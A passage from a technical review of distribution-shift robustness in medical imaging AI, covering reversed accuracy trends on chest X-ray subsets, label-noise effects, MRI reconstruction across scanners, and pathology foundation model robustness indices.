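| Only the weaker network | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 849 |

The chosen subset leaves out 151 of the X-rays that only the stronger network gets right. This makes the stronger network slightly less accurate than the weaker one on the remaining 849 X-rays, which are 85% of the total. The weaker network gets 650 of them right and the stronger network gets 649.

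In the real result, overall external accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on the 55,000 chosen images and on the other 16,433. If accuracy on the chosen images doesn't rise, each one-point gain overall requires a gain of at least 4.3 points on the others. The correlation on the chosen images doesn't measure how much accuracy the better networks lose on them, which could be 1 point or 20.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, puts the finding more strongly in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75% figure comes from the chest X-ray subset where internal and external accuracy have a correlation of about −0.5, so the network with the best internal accuracy would usually not be the worst there. Her claim fits the 42% subset much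 better, because the order of the networks is almost fully reversed in that subset.

The results on held-out networks rule out chance as the explanation. These networks make different random errors from the networks used to choose the images, so on a subset chosen by luck, the correlation across them would move back towards the positive one seen on a random subset. The result also counts against Mania and Sra's explanation of why internal and external accuracy fall on a line, since OODSelect could not find a subset with a negative correlation if weaker networks were rarely right where stronger ones were wrong.

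Held-out networks are only a partly independent check, since they learned from the same four datasets and many share an architecture with the networks used to choose the images. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with whole architecture families kept apart, for example using ResNets to choose images and vision transformers to test them. The correlation was weaker, but they report that the conclusions did not change. They did not hold out any X-rays, so the analysis shows that new networks behave the same way on the same images but doesn't show whether similar images could be found among new patients.

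The random subsets show that using fewer images does not by itself reverse the trend. In a further control, the researchers chose the external images least similar to the training images in CLIP's features. These images often gave positive correlations too, so unfamiliar appearance alone does not seem to explain the reversal.

The control that uses the images misclassified most often is less convincing. It is meant to separate shortcuts from images that are hard for everyone, for instance because the label is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues describe its correlations as near zero, but one reaches −0.44, at 7,500 X-rays. For subsets of 1,000 or fewer, the correlation is exactly 0.00, which is what one would get if every network failed on every image, leaving no variation to correlate. Many of those images may have wrong labels.

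Wrong labels could produce a reversed subset. On a yes-or-no question, a network that correctly reads a mislabelled X-ray is marked wrong, so better networks score worse on such images. Weak networks can also be right by accident. If the strong networks all misread a group of blurred X-rays as healthy, a network that guesses at random gets about half of them right, so accuracy on the group falls as networks improve, even though no shortcut is involved.

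One result suggests that wrong labels are not the whole explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models trained on images and text, without training them on the X-ray task. Across these models, internal accuracy and accuracy on the chosen X-rays had a correlation of at least 0.94. If most of the chosen images were mislabelled, the models with higher internal accuracy should have done worse on them here too. But general-purpose models may read X-rays so poorly that their scores mostly reflect how often they answer "finding", which would raise or lower both scores together. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take the result as evidence that these models are robust, because either both sets of images are unfamiliar to them or both may have been in their training data.

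### Who is in the subset

"No finding" is the correct answer for 39% of the chosen X-rays and 38% of all external ones, so the better networks probably don't do worse on the subset merely because they lean towards one answer. If they did, the subset would mostly contain images with the other answer. The share without findings could have been anywhere from 19% to 49% in a subset of 55,000.

Salaudeen and colleagues found statistically significant differences in patients' sex and race, in the presence of support devices such as tubes, and in "pleural other", a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs. They report that this last label applies to 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of all external ones. The 68% can't be a share of all the chosen X-rays, because only 61% of those show any finding. It may be the share among images for which the label exists. They also don't make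 clear whether these comparisons concern the subset of 55,000 or one of 5,000.

They conclude that networks that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the region between the lungs that includes the heart. They describe comparing how common each condition is in the subset. A direct test would plot accuracy on all patients with a pleural condition against internal accuracy, without selecting images first.

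They also found that subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. This is reassuring about the optimiser, but each subset comes from the same images, networks and objective, so the overlap is weak evidence that the images have anything medical in common.

A hospital choosing a network cannot use OODSelect to find its vulnerable patients in advance, because the method requires the correct label for every external image and hundreds of trained networks. By the researchers' criterion, the correlation on Camelyon17 takes 610 models to stabilise. The released subset is a list of particular images from Boston, so a radiologist in another city cannot use it to identify vulnerable patients. The subset's attributes also differ too little from those of the full set to provide a rule for doing so.

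The lists are more useful for research, such as testing whether pretrained networks are more accurate on the reversed subset than networks trained from scratch with the same internal accuracy. The 1,800 networks include both kinds, but Salaudeen and colleagues do not report them separately, so we don't know whether pretraining reduces the reversal. If pretraining only moves a network along the overall line, some patients could be worse off with the pretrained network.

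More simply, a hospital with a few hundred labelled cases of its own can compare its candidate networks separately on groups known beforehand, such as patients with chest tubes or with pleural disease. This would miss a reversal in a group that nobody thought of, but it doesn't require thousands of networks.

### Benchmarks that cannot catch a shortcut

OODSelect looks for shortcuts within external datasets that follow a line. A related argument is that such datasets are the wrong ones for studying shortcuts. It starts from a puzzling result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared training methods on seven datasets, each with images from several sources. Many of the methods were meant to help with unfamiliar sources, often by discouraging the use of shortcuts. But carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best of them on every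 dataset.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the choice of external data. A method that ignores shortcuts can outperform ordinary training on the external test only if relying on shortcuts lowers accuracy there. If the shortcuts still work, ordinary training benefits from them both internally and externally, and external accuracy rises with internal accuracy along a line. The researchers call such a benchmark misspecified. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for an external test to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still had this line.

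An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives one such condition. Outside the training data, the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse, or its signal must become much weaker relative to its noise. In the earlier stain colour example, the new hospital with a noise variance of 1, where using colour still helped, would be a misspecified test, and the one with a variance of 4 would be a good one.

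Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. If tubes are as common at the external hospital, a model that gets better at detecting them improves in both internal and external accuracy. Only untreated patients, who may be few, would reveal that the model relies on the tubes. The researchers recommend choosing benchmarks on which internal and external accuracy don't follow a line, and not averaging results over datasets.

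This argument explains why a linear relationship between internal and external accuracy cannot prove that a model avoids shortcuts. It is less clear that a benchmark with such a relationship is a bad one. A hospital that wants to know how a network will do on its own patients next year can use an external test that resembles those patients, whether or not the network uses shortcuts. If most tests at real hospitals produce a linear relationship, the harmful kind of shift may be uncommon, at least on average. This defence of the benchmarks is weaker where the errors fall on a small group for whom they are dangerous, such as patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

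The absence of a line between internal and external accuracy is also poor evidence that a benchmark tests shortcuts. Even if every good test of shortcuts lacks a line, a dataset can lack one for other reasons. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, repeated test images and changes in the structure of the noise both scattered the models. Researchers who chose benchmarks only because they lack a line could end up with small or badly labelled datasets. They would also need to know which shortcut changes between the sources. Salaudeen and Chiou suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, where the reason for the change is known.

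### When wrong labels reverse the trend

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a different explanation for a reversed trend, based mainly on errors in the training labels. The explanation applies only if the network fits the training labels exactly, including the wrong ones, and the images contain nuisance features, which are parts of the image that carry no information about the diagnosis.

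If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "pneumonia", the appearance of the lungs cannot explain the label, so a network that has to reproduce it must use something else in the image, such as the texture of a corner. Each wrong label that the network memorises gives some weight to another irrelevant feature. These features vary at random at the training hospital and their effects mostly cancel out, but they can all shift together at a new hospital.

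Suppose a linear classifier calls a case diseased if the total score is above 0, and the real signs of disease give a diseased patient a score of 1. The classifier also gives each of 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 at the training hospital, together they typically change the score by about 0.16, which rarely affects the diagnosis. If each feature then shifts by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25, and the classifier misses the disease. With only 20 nuisance features, the score would fall by 0.25 and the diagnosis would stay correct.

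Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. Let *m* be the number of nuisance features in use, with weights between τ and *M* in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ how much the shift varies, and *C* the highest score of any case that the classifier calls diseased. If *C* is at most τγ*m*, the probability that the shift flips the classifier's answer for such a case is at least

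$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

More wrong labels increase *m*, and so does a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels. In the simulations with 20% wrong labels, more training data therefore raised internal accuracy and lowered external accuracy.

The theorem depends on the shift being opposed to the classifier's weights. In Miller and colleagues' toy model, the shift has a random direction and is almost perpendicular to the weights. Sanyal and colleagues' simulation builds the shift from each trained classifier's own weights so that every nuisance feature moves in the harmful direction. When they made the shift closer to perpendicular, the usual positive trend returned. There is no reason to expect the shift from a new scanner to oppose a particular network's weights, so the simulation shows a worst case.

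In their experiments with images, they fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, using satellite images in which the region predicted the label for 90% of the training images. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted all the corrupted labels, higher internal accuracy went with lower external accuracy. With clean labels, the correlation was positive. It was still positive but weaker when labels were corrupted but early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower networks kept the networks from fitting every label. When they removed the link between region and label but kept the corrupted labels, the correlation was close to zero. The negative correlation therefore needed both the link between region and label and the memorised errors, and ImageNet pretraining did not prevent it.

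In this experiment the shortcut alone did not reverse the trend, although Teney and colleagues proved that a shortcut can do so without any wrong labels. The two results are compatible if the satellite shortcut changed too little between the training and external images. Wrong labels may then reduce the amount of change needed to reverse the trend.

### Labels that software reads from reports

Most labels in the large chest X-ray collections come from software that reads radiologists' reports, so some are bound to be wrong. The label "finding" or "no finding" is especially prone to error because a mistake about any one condition can change it. If the software wrongly detected each of 12 conditions in 1% of healthy patients, and these errors were independent, about 11% of healthy patients would be labeled "finding". A radiologist may also leave an old, known condition out of a follow-up report.

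Sanyal and colleagues did not test medical images, and the conditions their explanation requires may be uncommon in practice. Their satellite experiment had a much higher share of wrong labels than one would expect from software that extracts labels from reports. On a simpler task with coloured digits, external accuracy still rose with internal accuracy when they corrupted few labels, and the trend reversed only when they corrupted many. Teams also often stop training when validation performance peaks, which tends to prevent a network from memorising every label. The risk of a reversal is probably greatest when a team fine-tunes a large pretrained network to convergence on a few thousand cases from one hospital, because such a network can easily fit every label.

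Software errors are also not random, although the experiments assume they are. If radiologists in one hospital's intensive care unit reported only what had changed since the previous day, the software would label many very ill patients "no finding". A network could then learn to associate breathing tubes and portable scanners with healthy lungs, without memorising anything. This shortcut would fail at a hospital with fuller reports.

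Wrong labels in the external data could also reverse the trend on some X-rays. Sanyal and colleagues avoided this by keeping the labels in their external tests clean, but MIMIC-CXR's labels also come from reports. If 10% of them were wrong at random, the overall trend would stay positive but flatten slightly. OODSelect could still pick out the mislabelled X-rays, on which better networks score worse, and add about as many correctly labelled ones before the trend in the subset stopped being negative. Wrong labels alone could therefore produce a reversed subset of roughly 20% of the images. By the same estimate, a reversed subset of 77% would require wrong labels on more than 38% of the X-rays, which is hard to believe.

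Wrong labels may explain part of the chest X-ray result but probably not most of it. Radiologists could check this by rereading a few hundred X-rays from the reversed subset and a few hundred from the rest, without seeing the labels. If the labels were wrong about equally often in both groups, label errors would be a poor explanation for the difference between them. Salaudeen and colleagues could also repeat the search with VinDr as the external set, since radiologists labelled its images directly.

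## MRI reconstruction across scanners and body parts

Wrong diagnostic labels don't affect MRI reconstruction, because both the network's output and the correct answer are images. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) was one of the first uses of the line analysis in medical imaging. Miller and colleagues mention it as concurrent work that found linear trends in MRI.

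### Rebuilding an image from part of its measurements

An MRI scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. Collecting these values line by line takes time, so accelerated MRI skips some lines. At the fourfold acceleration common in research, the scanner collects the central 8% of lines, which hold the lowest frequencies, and a sample of the others.

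Filling the gaps with zeros gives an image with ghost copies of the anatomy laid over it, an error called aliasing. A reconstruction method removes the ghosts using knowledge of what such images look like. To train or test a method, researchers take a complete scan, delete lines from it, and compare the method's output with the image from the complete scan.

The usual score is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window with pixel values *x* in one image and *y* in the other,

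$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

Here μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ₍xy₎ the covariance, and the constants *c* prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The first factor falls when the images differ in brightness, and the second when they differ in contrast or in the pattern of light and dark.

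A reconstruction that is perfect except that every pixel is 20% too bright has an SSIM of about 0.97. Radiologists would hardly notice the error because they adjust brightness and contrast while reading, but the 0.03 loss is as large as many differences between methods. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2023) found that similar, barely visible mismatches lowered SSIM on external data, so they matched each output's mean and variance to those of the reference image before scoring it.

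### Trained and untrained methods on one line

Darestani and colleagues compared two networks trained on complete scans, U-Net and the more accurate VarNet, with two methods that need no training, ℓ1-minimisation and ConvDecoder. ℓ1-minimisation searches for an image that fits the measurements and can be described with few wavelet coefficients. ConvDecoder is a network that starts from random weights and is fitted to the measurements of each scan. Both untrained methods have settings that must be tuned on example data. To widen the range of scores, the researchers added smaller versions of the networks and other versions of the untrained methods, for about 15 variants in total.

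| Shift | Trained or tuned on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Another knee dataset | fastMRI knee scans, from New York University | 18 knee volumes from Stanford, with slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm |
| Another body part | Knees or brains | 100 images of the other body part |
| Difficult images | fastMRI knee scans | The 100 of 995 knee images that a fifth network reconstructed worst |

All methods scored lower by similar amounts under each shift, and the best method on familiar data usually stayed the best. Darestani and colleagues describe the relation between scores on familiar and shifted data as linear, but they show the fits only in plots and give no R² in the text. VarNet was very sensitive to the different resolution of the Stanford knee scans, and it fit the linear trend there only after they raised the resolution by hand.

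On the difficult images, the gap between the fitted line and the diagonal was a constant *c*, so the line had the form OOD = ID − *c*. A method's effective robustness is therefore *c* minus its drop, which makes it fair to compare methods by their raw drops, unlike in the classification examples, where models on the same line had different drops.

Darestani and colleagues were surprised that untrained methods lost as much as trained ones, because untrained methods have only a few settings fitted to the tuning data. A small experiment by Lin and Heckel suggests an explanation for the similar losses. They tuned ℓ1-minimisation on one type of knee image, where it scored 0.792, and applied it to fat-suppressed knee images from a weaker scanner, where it scored 0.602. Tuning it for the second type raised that score only to 0.609, so nearly all of the 0.19 drop came from the images being harder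 to reconstruct. If a trained network loses about as much as ℓ1-minimisation on the Stanford knees, harder images may explain most of its loss too.

Differences in difficulty between test sets can also hide a loss in performance. In *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026), filling the missing lines with zeros, which requires no training or tuning, gives an SSIM of 0.691 on knees and 0.785 on brains. Darestani and colleagues also found that all methods scored higher on brains, so a network trained on knees can do better on brains than on knees (a negative performance drop).

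They addressed this by scoring each method twice on the same images, once after training or tuning on that body part and once after training or tuning on the other. The difference between the two scores reflects only the change in training or tuning data. All methods' scores still dropped by similar amounts on average, but VarNet and U-Net left visible aliasing in some brain images after training on knees, while ConvDecoder was more stable.

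Later evidence also suggests that a single line does not fit all methods. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a trained variational network, the same type of network as VarNet, performed worse on fat-suppressed knee images than on ordinary ones. Total variation, a classical method that favours images with few abrupt changes, held up well. The agreement in 2021 may therefore depend on the particular shifts and on how carefully the researchers corrected for resolution.

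### Why reconstruction errors can fall on a line

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, give a theoretical reason for linear relations in tasks with numerical outputs. In their simplest case, a linear model predicts a number from an image's features. The features at each source vary only in certain directions, and the correct weights β lie within the directions present in the training data. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, then shrinks the learned weights to αβ, with α between 0 and 1. The squared errors at the two sources are

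$$R_{\mathrm{ID}} = (1-\alpha)^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{ID}}^2, \qquad R_{\mathrm{OOD}} = (1-\alpha)^2 s\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{OOD}}^2$$

where σ² is the noise at each source and *s* is the share of β, in squared length, that lies in the directions present at the new source. Both errors depend on the model only through (1 − α)², so eliminating that term leaves a straight line:

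$$R_{\mathrm{OOD}} = s\,(R_{\mathrm{ID}} - \sigma_{\mathrm{ID}}^2) + \sigma_{\mathrm{OOD}}^2$$

Noisier scans at the new hospital raise the line, and a smaller overlap between the sources flattens it. The relation is linear in the raw errors, without a probit transform. LeJeune and colleagues also prove an approximately linear relation for linear reconstruction problems in which both the signal's directions and the noise level change. They suggest that independent mechanisms produce the lines in regression and classification.

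The theory covers linear models with squared error, while VarNet is far from linear and the MRI studies mostly use SSIM. It also considers only models that differ in how strongly they shrink the weights, or in similar training choices, and does not predict that VarNet and ℓ1-minimisation should fall on the same line.

### Training on several scanners and body parts

Lin and Heckel tested whether more varied training data give a network effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it. They divided the fastMRI scans into sources by body part, contrast (the scanner settings that determine which tissues look bright) and scanner, and took 2,048 training images from each source. They then tested shifts from knees to brains, from other brain contrasts to T2-weighted images, and from 1.5-tesla to 3-tesla scanners.

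For each shift, the baseline was a line fitted to networks trained on the single source that worked best for the new data. These networks included U-Nets, VarNets and vision transformers, and some were stopped early or trained on a quarter of the data to give a range of scores. Networks trained on all the sources together lay above the line in all three shifts. Networks that had also trained on data from the new source did better still, so combining sources closed only part of the gap.

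Lin and Heckel made the test strict by choosing the best single source as the baseline according to its score on the new data, which a developer would not have. But they also made it more lenient by showing only the score on that source on the horizontal axis, although the networks trained on varied data had learned from five to seven sources. Shi and colleagues showed for photographs that an ID test covering only part of the training data can make a network look more robust than it is.

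In a larger experiment, Lin and Heckel trained each type of network on 413,000 image slices from 13 datasets and compared it with the same type trained only on fastMRI knees or only on fastMRI brains. The table gives VarNet's results on LPIPS, a score that compares two images through the features of a pretrained network and agrees better with radiologists than SSIM does. Lower scores are better. The last column shows how much of the gap the varied training closed between the better fastMRI network and a network trained on the test dataset itself.

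| Tested on | Trained on fastMRI knees | Trained on fastMRI brains | Trained on 13 datasets | Trained on the test dataset | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI knees (ID) | 0.209 | 0.246 | 0.210 | 0.209 | – |
| fastMRI brains (ID) | 0.226 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 | – |
| CC-359, brains in side view | 0.306 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
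| NYU knees | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| M4Raw GRE, brains at 0.3 tesla | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

The network trained on 13 datasets matched the specialised networks on fastMRI knees and brains and did better on all four of the other datasets. Because the ID scores were equal, the whole improvement counts as effective robustness. This is the clearest case so far in medical imaging of varied training data increasing effective robustness. The gain varied greatly, though, and was generally smaller for the other two types of network. On the CC-359 brains, for example, the U-Net closed about half of its gap.

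The largest gain, on CC-359, is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. CC-359 consists of 3D scans of 67 people, which Lin and Heckel cut into slices in three directions. The front and top views were in the training collection, and only the side view counted as out-of-distribution. The network had therefore trained on images from the same scanners, and perhaps of the same people, unless the random split kept each person's views together. M4Raw GRE has a similar overlap, since the training data included other contrasts from the same 0.3-tesla scanner, but its gain on LPIPS was slight.

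Lin and Heckel think that variety in the training data helps because new images then differ less from the training images. They used CLIP's features to find the most similar training image for each test image, and found that higher average similarity went with better reconstruction. This fits Miller and colleagues' theorem, in which data that carry information about the shift can lift a model above the line. It also means that a 14th hospital benefits only if some of the 13 datasets resemble its scans.

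Two other studies are consistent with this. In *Resolution-Robust 3D MRI Reconstruction with 2D Diffusion Priors* (2024), training on scans of several resolutions protected best against a change in resolution. *Improving Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI With Data Filtering* (2025) reports a large gain on knee images from raising the share of knee scans in the training data, and a smaller further gain from selecting the training images most similar to the validation images.

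### Losing the gain through more training

Miller and colleagues found that varying the training duration moved image classifiers along the line, but in MRI reconstruction it can move models off the line. When Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on T2-weighted brain images for 60 epochs, its score on knees peaked at about epoch 15 and then fell, while its score on brains kept rising slightly. VarNet and the vision transformer behaved similarly, and using a different optimiser did not prevent the effect. Lin and Heckel call this distributional overfitting and recommend stopping training once ID improvement becomes marginal.

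Fine-tuning had a similar drawback. Networks trained on 13 datasets and then fine-tuned on one of the four new datasets improved on that dataset but got worse on the other three. A hospital that adapts a broadly trained network to its own scanner should therefore test the network again before sharing it with a partner hospital or using it on a new scanner of its own.

### Pretraining on everyday images

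The experiments with 13 datasets varied the scans used for the task itself, so they did not test whether pretraining on other kinds of images has the same effect. Most of the evidence on that question is from 2026.

*Beyond Training from Scratch* (2026) compares networks built on pretrained image encoders with UNETR, a transformer trained from scratch, on two heart MRI datasets. The pretrained networks did better when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. The paper interprets this as improved robustness, but the pretrained networks also beat UNETR with every amount of training data, so these results do not show whether their external gain exceeds what higher internal accuracy would predict.

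*Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?* (2026) provides a more informative comparison because the ranking of the networks changes. VarNet did better on in-distribution heart scans. On knee and brain scans, its quality fell faster as the measurements became sparser, and networks with encoders pretrained on everyday images matched or outperformed it. If the line through networks trained from scratch slopes upwards, a network with a lower ID score than VarNet should also have a lower OOD score. A network with a lower ID score but a higher OOD score therefore has higher effective robustness than VarNet, whatever the slope. But the comparison includes no other networks trained from scratch, so VarNet may lie below the line. Pretraining on medical images did not guarantee good results, since one such encoder, CMR-DINOv2, did consistently worse.

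Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, trained a general-purpose transformer almost entirely on everyday photographs instead of scans. They turned the photographs into 1.1 million simulated MRI measurements, with random receiver coils and varying noise. Trained on simulated data alone, the model was competitive on fastMRI brains, the only in-distribution dataset, and much better on external scans than the same transformer trained on real fastMRI brains. Since the architecture was the same, the gain came from the training data, and most of it exceeds what the in-distribution scores would predict.

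Their full model, SIM, was trained on both the simulated data and fastMRI brain data. The table compares the largest drops in PSNR from the ID dataset to an external one. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which a difference of 10 decibels (dB) corresponds to a tenfold difference in squared error.

| Model | Largest drop in PSNR | Largest drop in SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| VarNet, trained on fastMRI brains | 10.01 dB | 0.067 |
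| SIM | 5.64 dB | 0.033 |

These drops partly reflect how difficult the external images are. Comparing methods on the same images avoids this problem, and SIM beat the next-best method on all eight external benchmarks, by 0.008 to 0.045 in SSIM. Shang and colleagues did not fit a baseline relating ID to external performance, but SIM and VarNet did about equally well on the ID data, so most of the difference should be effective robustness. The study used only one ID dataset, and no independent group has repeated it yet.

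Two radiologists found large differences in image quality between SIM and VarNet, despite the seemingly small differences in SSIM. They rated reconstructions of 150 brain scans from a hospital in Shenzhen without knowing which method had produced them. At the lowest acceleration, they judged all of SIM's images usable for diagnosis, while VarNet's never scored above 3 out of 5 for quality. At the highest, they judged 66% to 100% of VarNet's images non-diagnostic, depending on the contrast, compared with 0% to 4% of SIM's. Shang and colleagues explain that averaging over all pixels hides local artefacts, which radiologists cannot accept because they might look like lesions. A network's position relative to an SSIM line is therefore weak evidence of whether its images are safe to read.

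### Why reconstruction may be more regular than diagnosis

Reconstruction networks seem to follow a common trend more readily than tumour classifiers. Several differences between the tasks could explain this, but that is mostly an inference, since no one has tested reconstruction and diagnosis side by side on the same scans.

A reconstruction network's target is the complete scan, so unlike Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, it can't improve by using disease rates to guess which patients are likely to be ill. Errors in the reference are also rarer, although Darestani and colleagues found a few noisy reference images among their difficult cases, and every method scored badly on them.

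The measurements also limit how wrong the output can be. A classifier can base its output on any cue in the image, but a reconstruction has to agree with the lines the scanner recorded, and VarNet checks this agreement at each step. The score is also less noisy, because SSIM averages over all the windows in an image, whereas a yes-or-no diagnosis is either right or wrong.

Lin and Heckel offer a further reason, the intuition that reconstruction networks learn local patterns, such as edges and textures, and that lesions consist of patterns that also occur in healthy tissue. In their experiments, networks trained only on brain scans without abnormalities reconstructed small abnormalities about as well as networks also trained on abnormal scans, both with an SSIM of about 0.948.

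Reconstruction models can still learn shortcuts. When Shang and colleagues trained VarNet on a single brain contrast, it did well on that contrast and worse on the other three, presumably because it had learned how bright each tissue should look in that contrast. The model trained with simulated data performed about equally well on all four. A hospital that changes its scanning protocol can therefore lose image quality even if its scanner and patients stay the same.

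## Pathology foundation models and the signature of the hospital

Fitting a baseline line requires testing many networks on the same pair of datasets, and ordinary networks did not produce a usable line for tumour patches from an unseen hospital. Much of the robustness research on pathology foundation models instead examines how strongly a pretrained model's features reflect the hospital that supplied the tissue.

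A pathology foundation model is a network pretrained, mostly without labels, on patches from thousands or millions of tissue slides. For each patch it outputs a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, called the patch's features. Teams often leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier on these features for their own task.

If the network gives a breast tumour patch features most similar to those of breast tumours from other hospitals, the features mainly reflect disease. If the most similar features belong to other tissues from the same hospital, the features mainly reflect staining and scanning, and a classifier trained on them can easily learn to identify the hospital instead of the disease.

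### Counting neighbours

To measure which of the two dominates, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index. For each patch, they find the 50 patches with the most similar features, using the angle between the two lists of numbers as the distance. They count how many of the 50 show the same cancer type and how many come from the same hospital, add up both counts over all patches, and divide the first total by the second:

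$$R = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here *Tᵢ* is the number of patch *i*'s 50 neighbours that share its cancer type, and *Hᵢ* is the number that share its hospital. If 30 of a typical patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 25 share its hospital, the index is 1.2.

De Jong and colleagues drew the patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides. They chose five cancer types and five hospitals, took ten slides for each of the 20 available combinations, and cut ten patches from each slide, for a total of 2,000. Of the ten foundation models they tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

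Features made of random numbers would have an index of about 1 on these 2,000 patches, because two randomly chosen patches share a cancer type 21% of the time and a hospital 21% of the time. An index of 1 therefore does not mean that a model is halfway to being robust. The formula also counts neighbours that share both cancer type and hospital, including patches from the same slide. These neighbours add equally to both totals, which pulls the index towards 1.

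A logistic regression on the features identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy for all ten models, and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. De Jong and colleagues also checked whether the hospital contributed to mistakes. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got a patch's cancer type wrong, they looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong answer. If the hospital didn't matter, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

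Phikon-v2 also had the highest accuracy in predicting cancer type, at 83.0%. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy in predicting cancer type and accuracy in predicting the hospital is about 0.85, based on the published accuracies. The index is therefore not just another measure of ID accuracy. De Jong and colleagues doubt that the high accuracies would hold at new hospitals, but they did not test any classifier at a hospital missing from its training data.

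### From one dataset to a benchmark

The same three researchers are among the developers of PathoROB, a public benchmark for the robustness of pathology foundation models. It was published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, according to BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute involved in the work. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) summarise its results in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, reporting that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that scores correlated with the amount of training data at 0.692. Models still lost accuracy across hospitals even when stain colours were normalised and the features were statistically corrected for hospital differences.

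These scores are not on the same scale as the original index. PathoROB ignores neighbours that share both tissue class and hospital with the patch, and those that share neither. It keeps two kinds of neighbour: those with the same tissue class from another hospital (SO) and those with another tissue class from the same hospital (OS). The index is the share of SO among them:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{SO}_i}{\sum_i (\mathrm{SO}_i + \mathrm{OS}_i)}$$

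The score runs from 0 to 1. The threshold for a good score depends on the dataset, because the number of classes and hospitals determines what random features would score. PathoROB's Camelyon data have two tissue classes and two hospitals, so random features would score 0.5. Its Tolkach-ESCA data, patches of oesophageal tissue, have six classes and three hospitals, so random features would score about 0.29.

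### A margin for every patch

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that counting neighbours inside a fixed window often misses the informative ones. On the Camelyon data, PathoROB uses the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch. Most of these share both tissue class and hospital with the patch, and the first informative neighbour typically appears at about rank 149. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to PathoROB's index, so two models' scores can be based on different patches.

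Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches outward from each patch until it finds the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind, and averages their distances. With *d*₍SO₎ for the same tissue class at another hospital and *d*₍OS₎ for another tissue class at the same hospital, the margin is

$$\mathrm{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{\mathrm{OS}} - d_{\mathrm{SO}}}{d_{\mathrm{OS}} + d_{\mathrm{SO}}}$$

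A margin of 0.20 means the misleading neighbours are 1.5 times as far away as the matching ones. A margin of −0.44 means the matching ones are about 2.6 times as far away as the misleading ones. The next table shows Camelyon results for five of the 20 pathology models and for DINOv2-B, a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The two accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers on the same features.

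| Model | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness Index (0 to 1) | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 35% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% |
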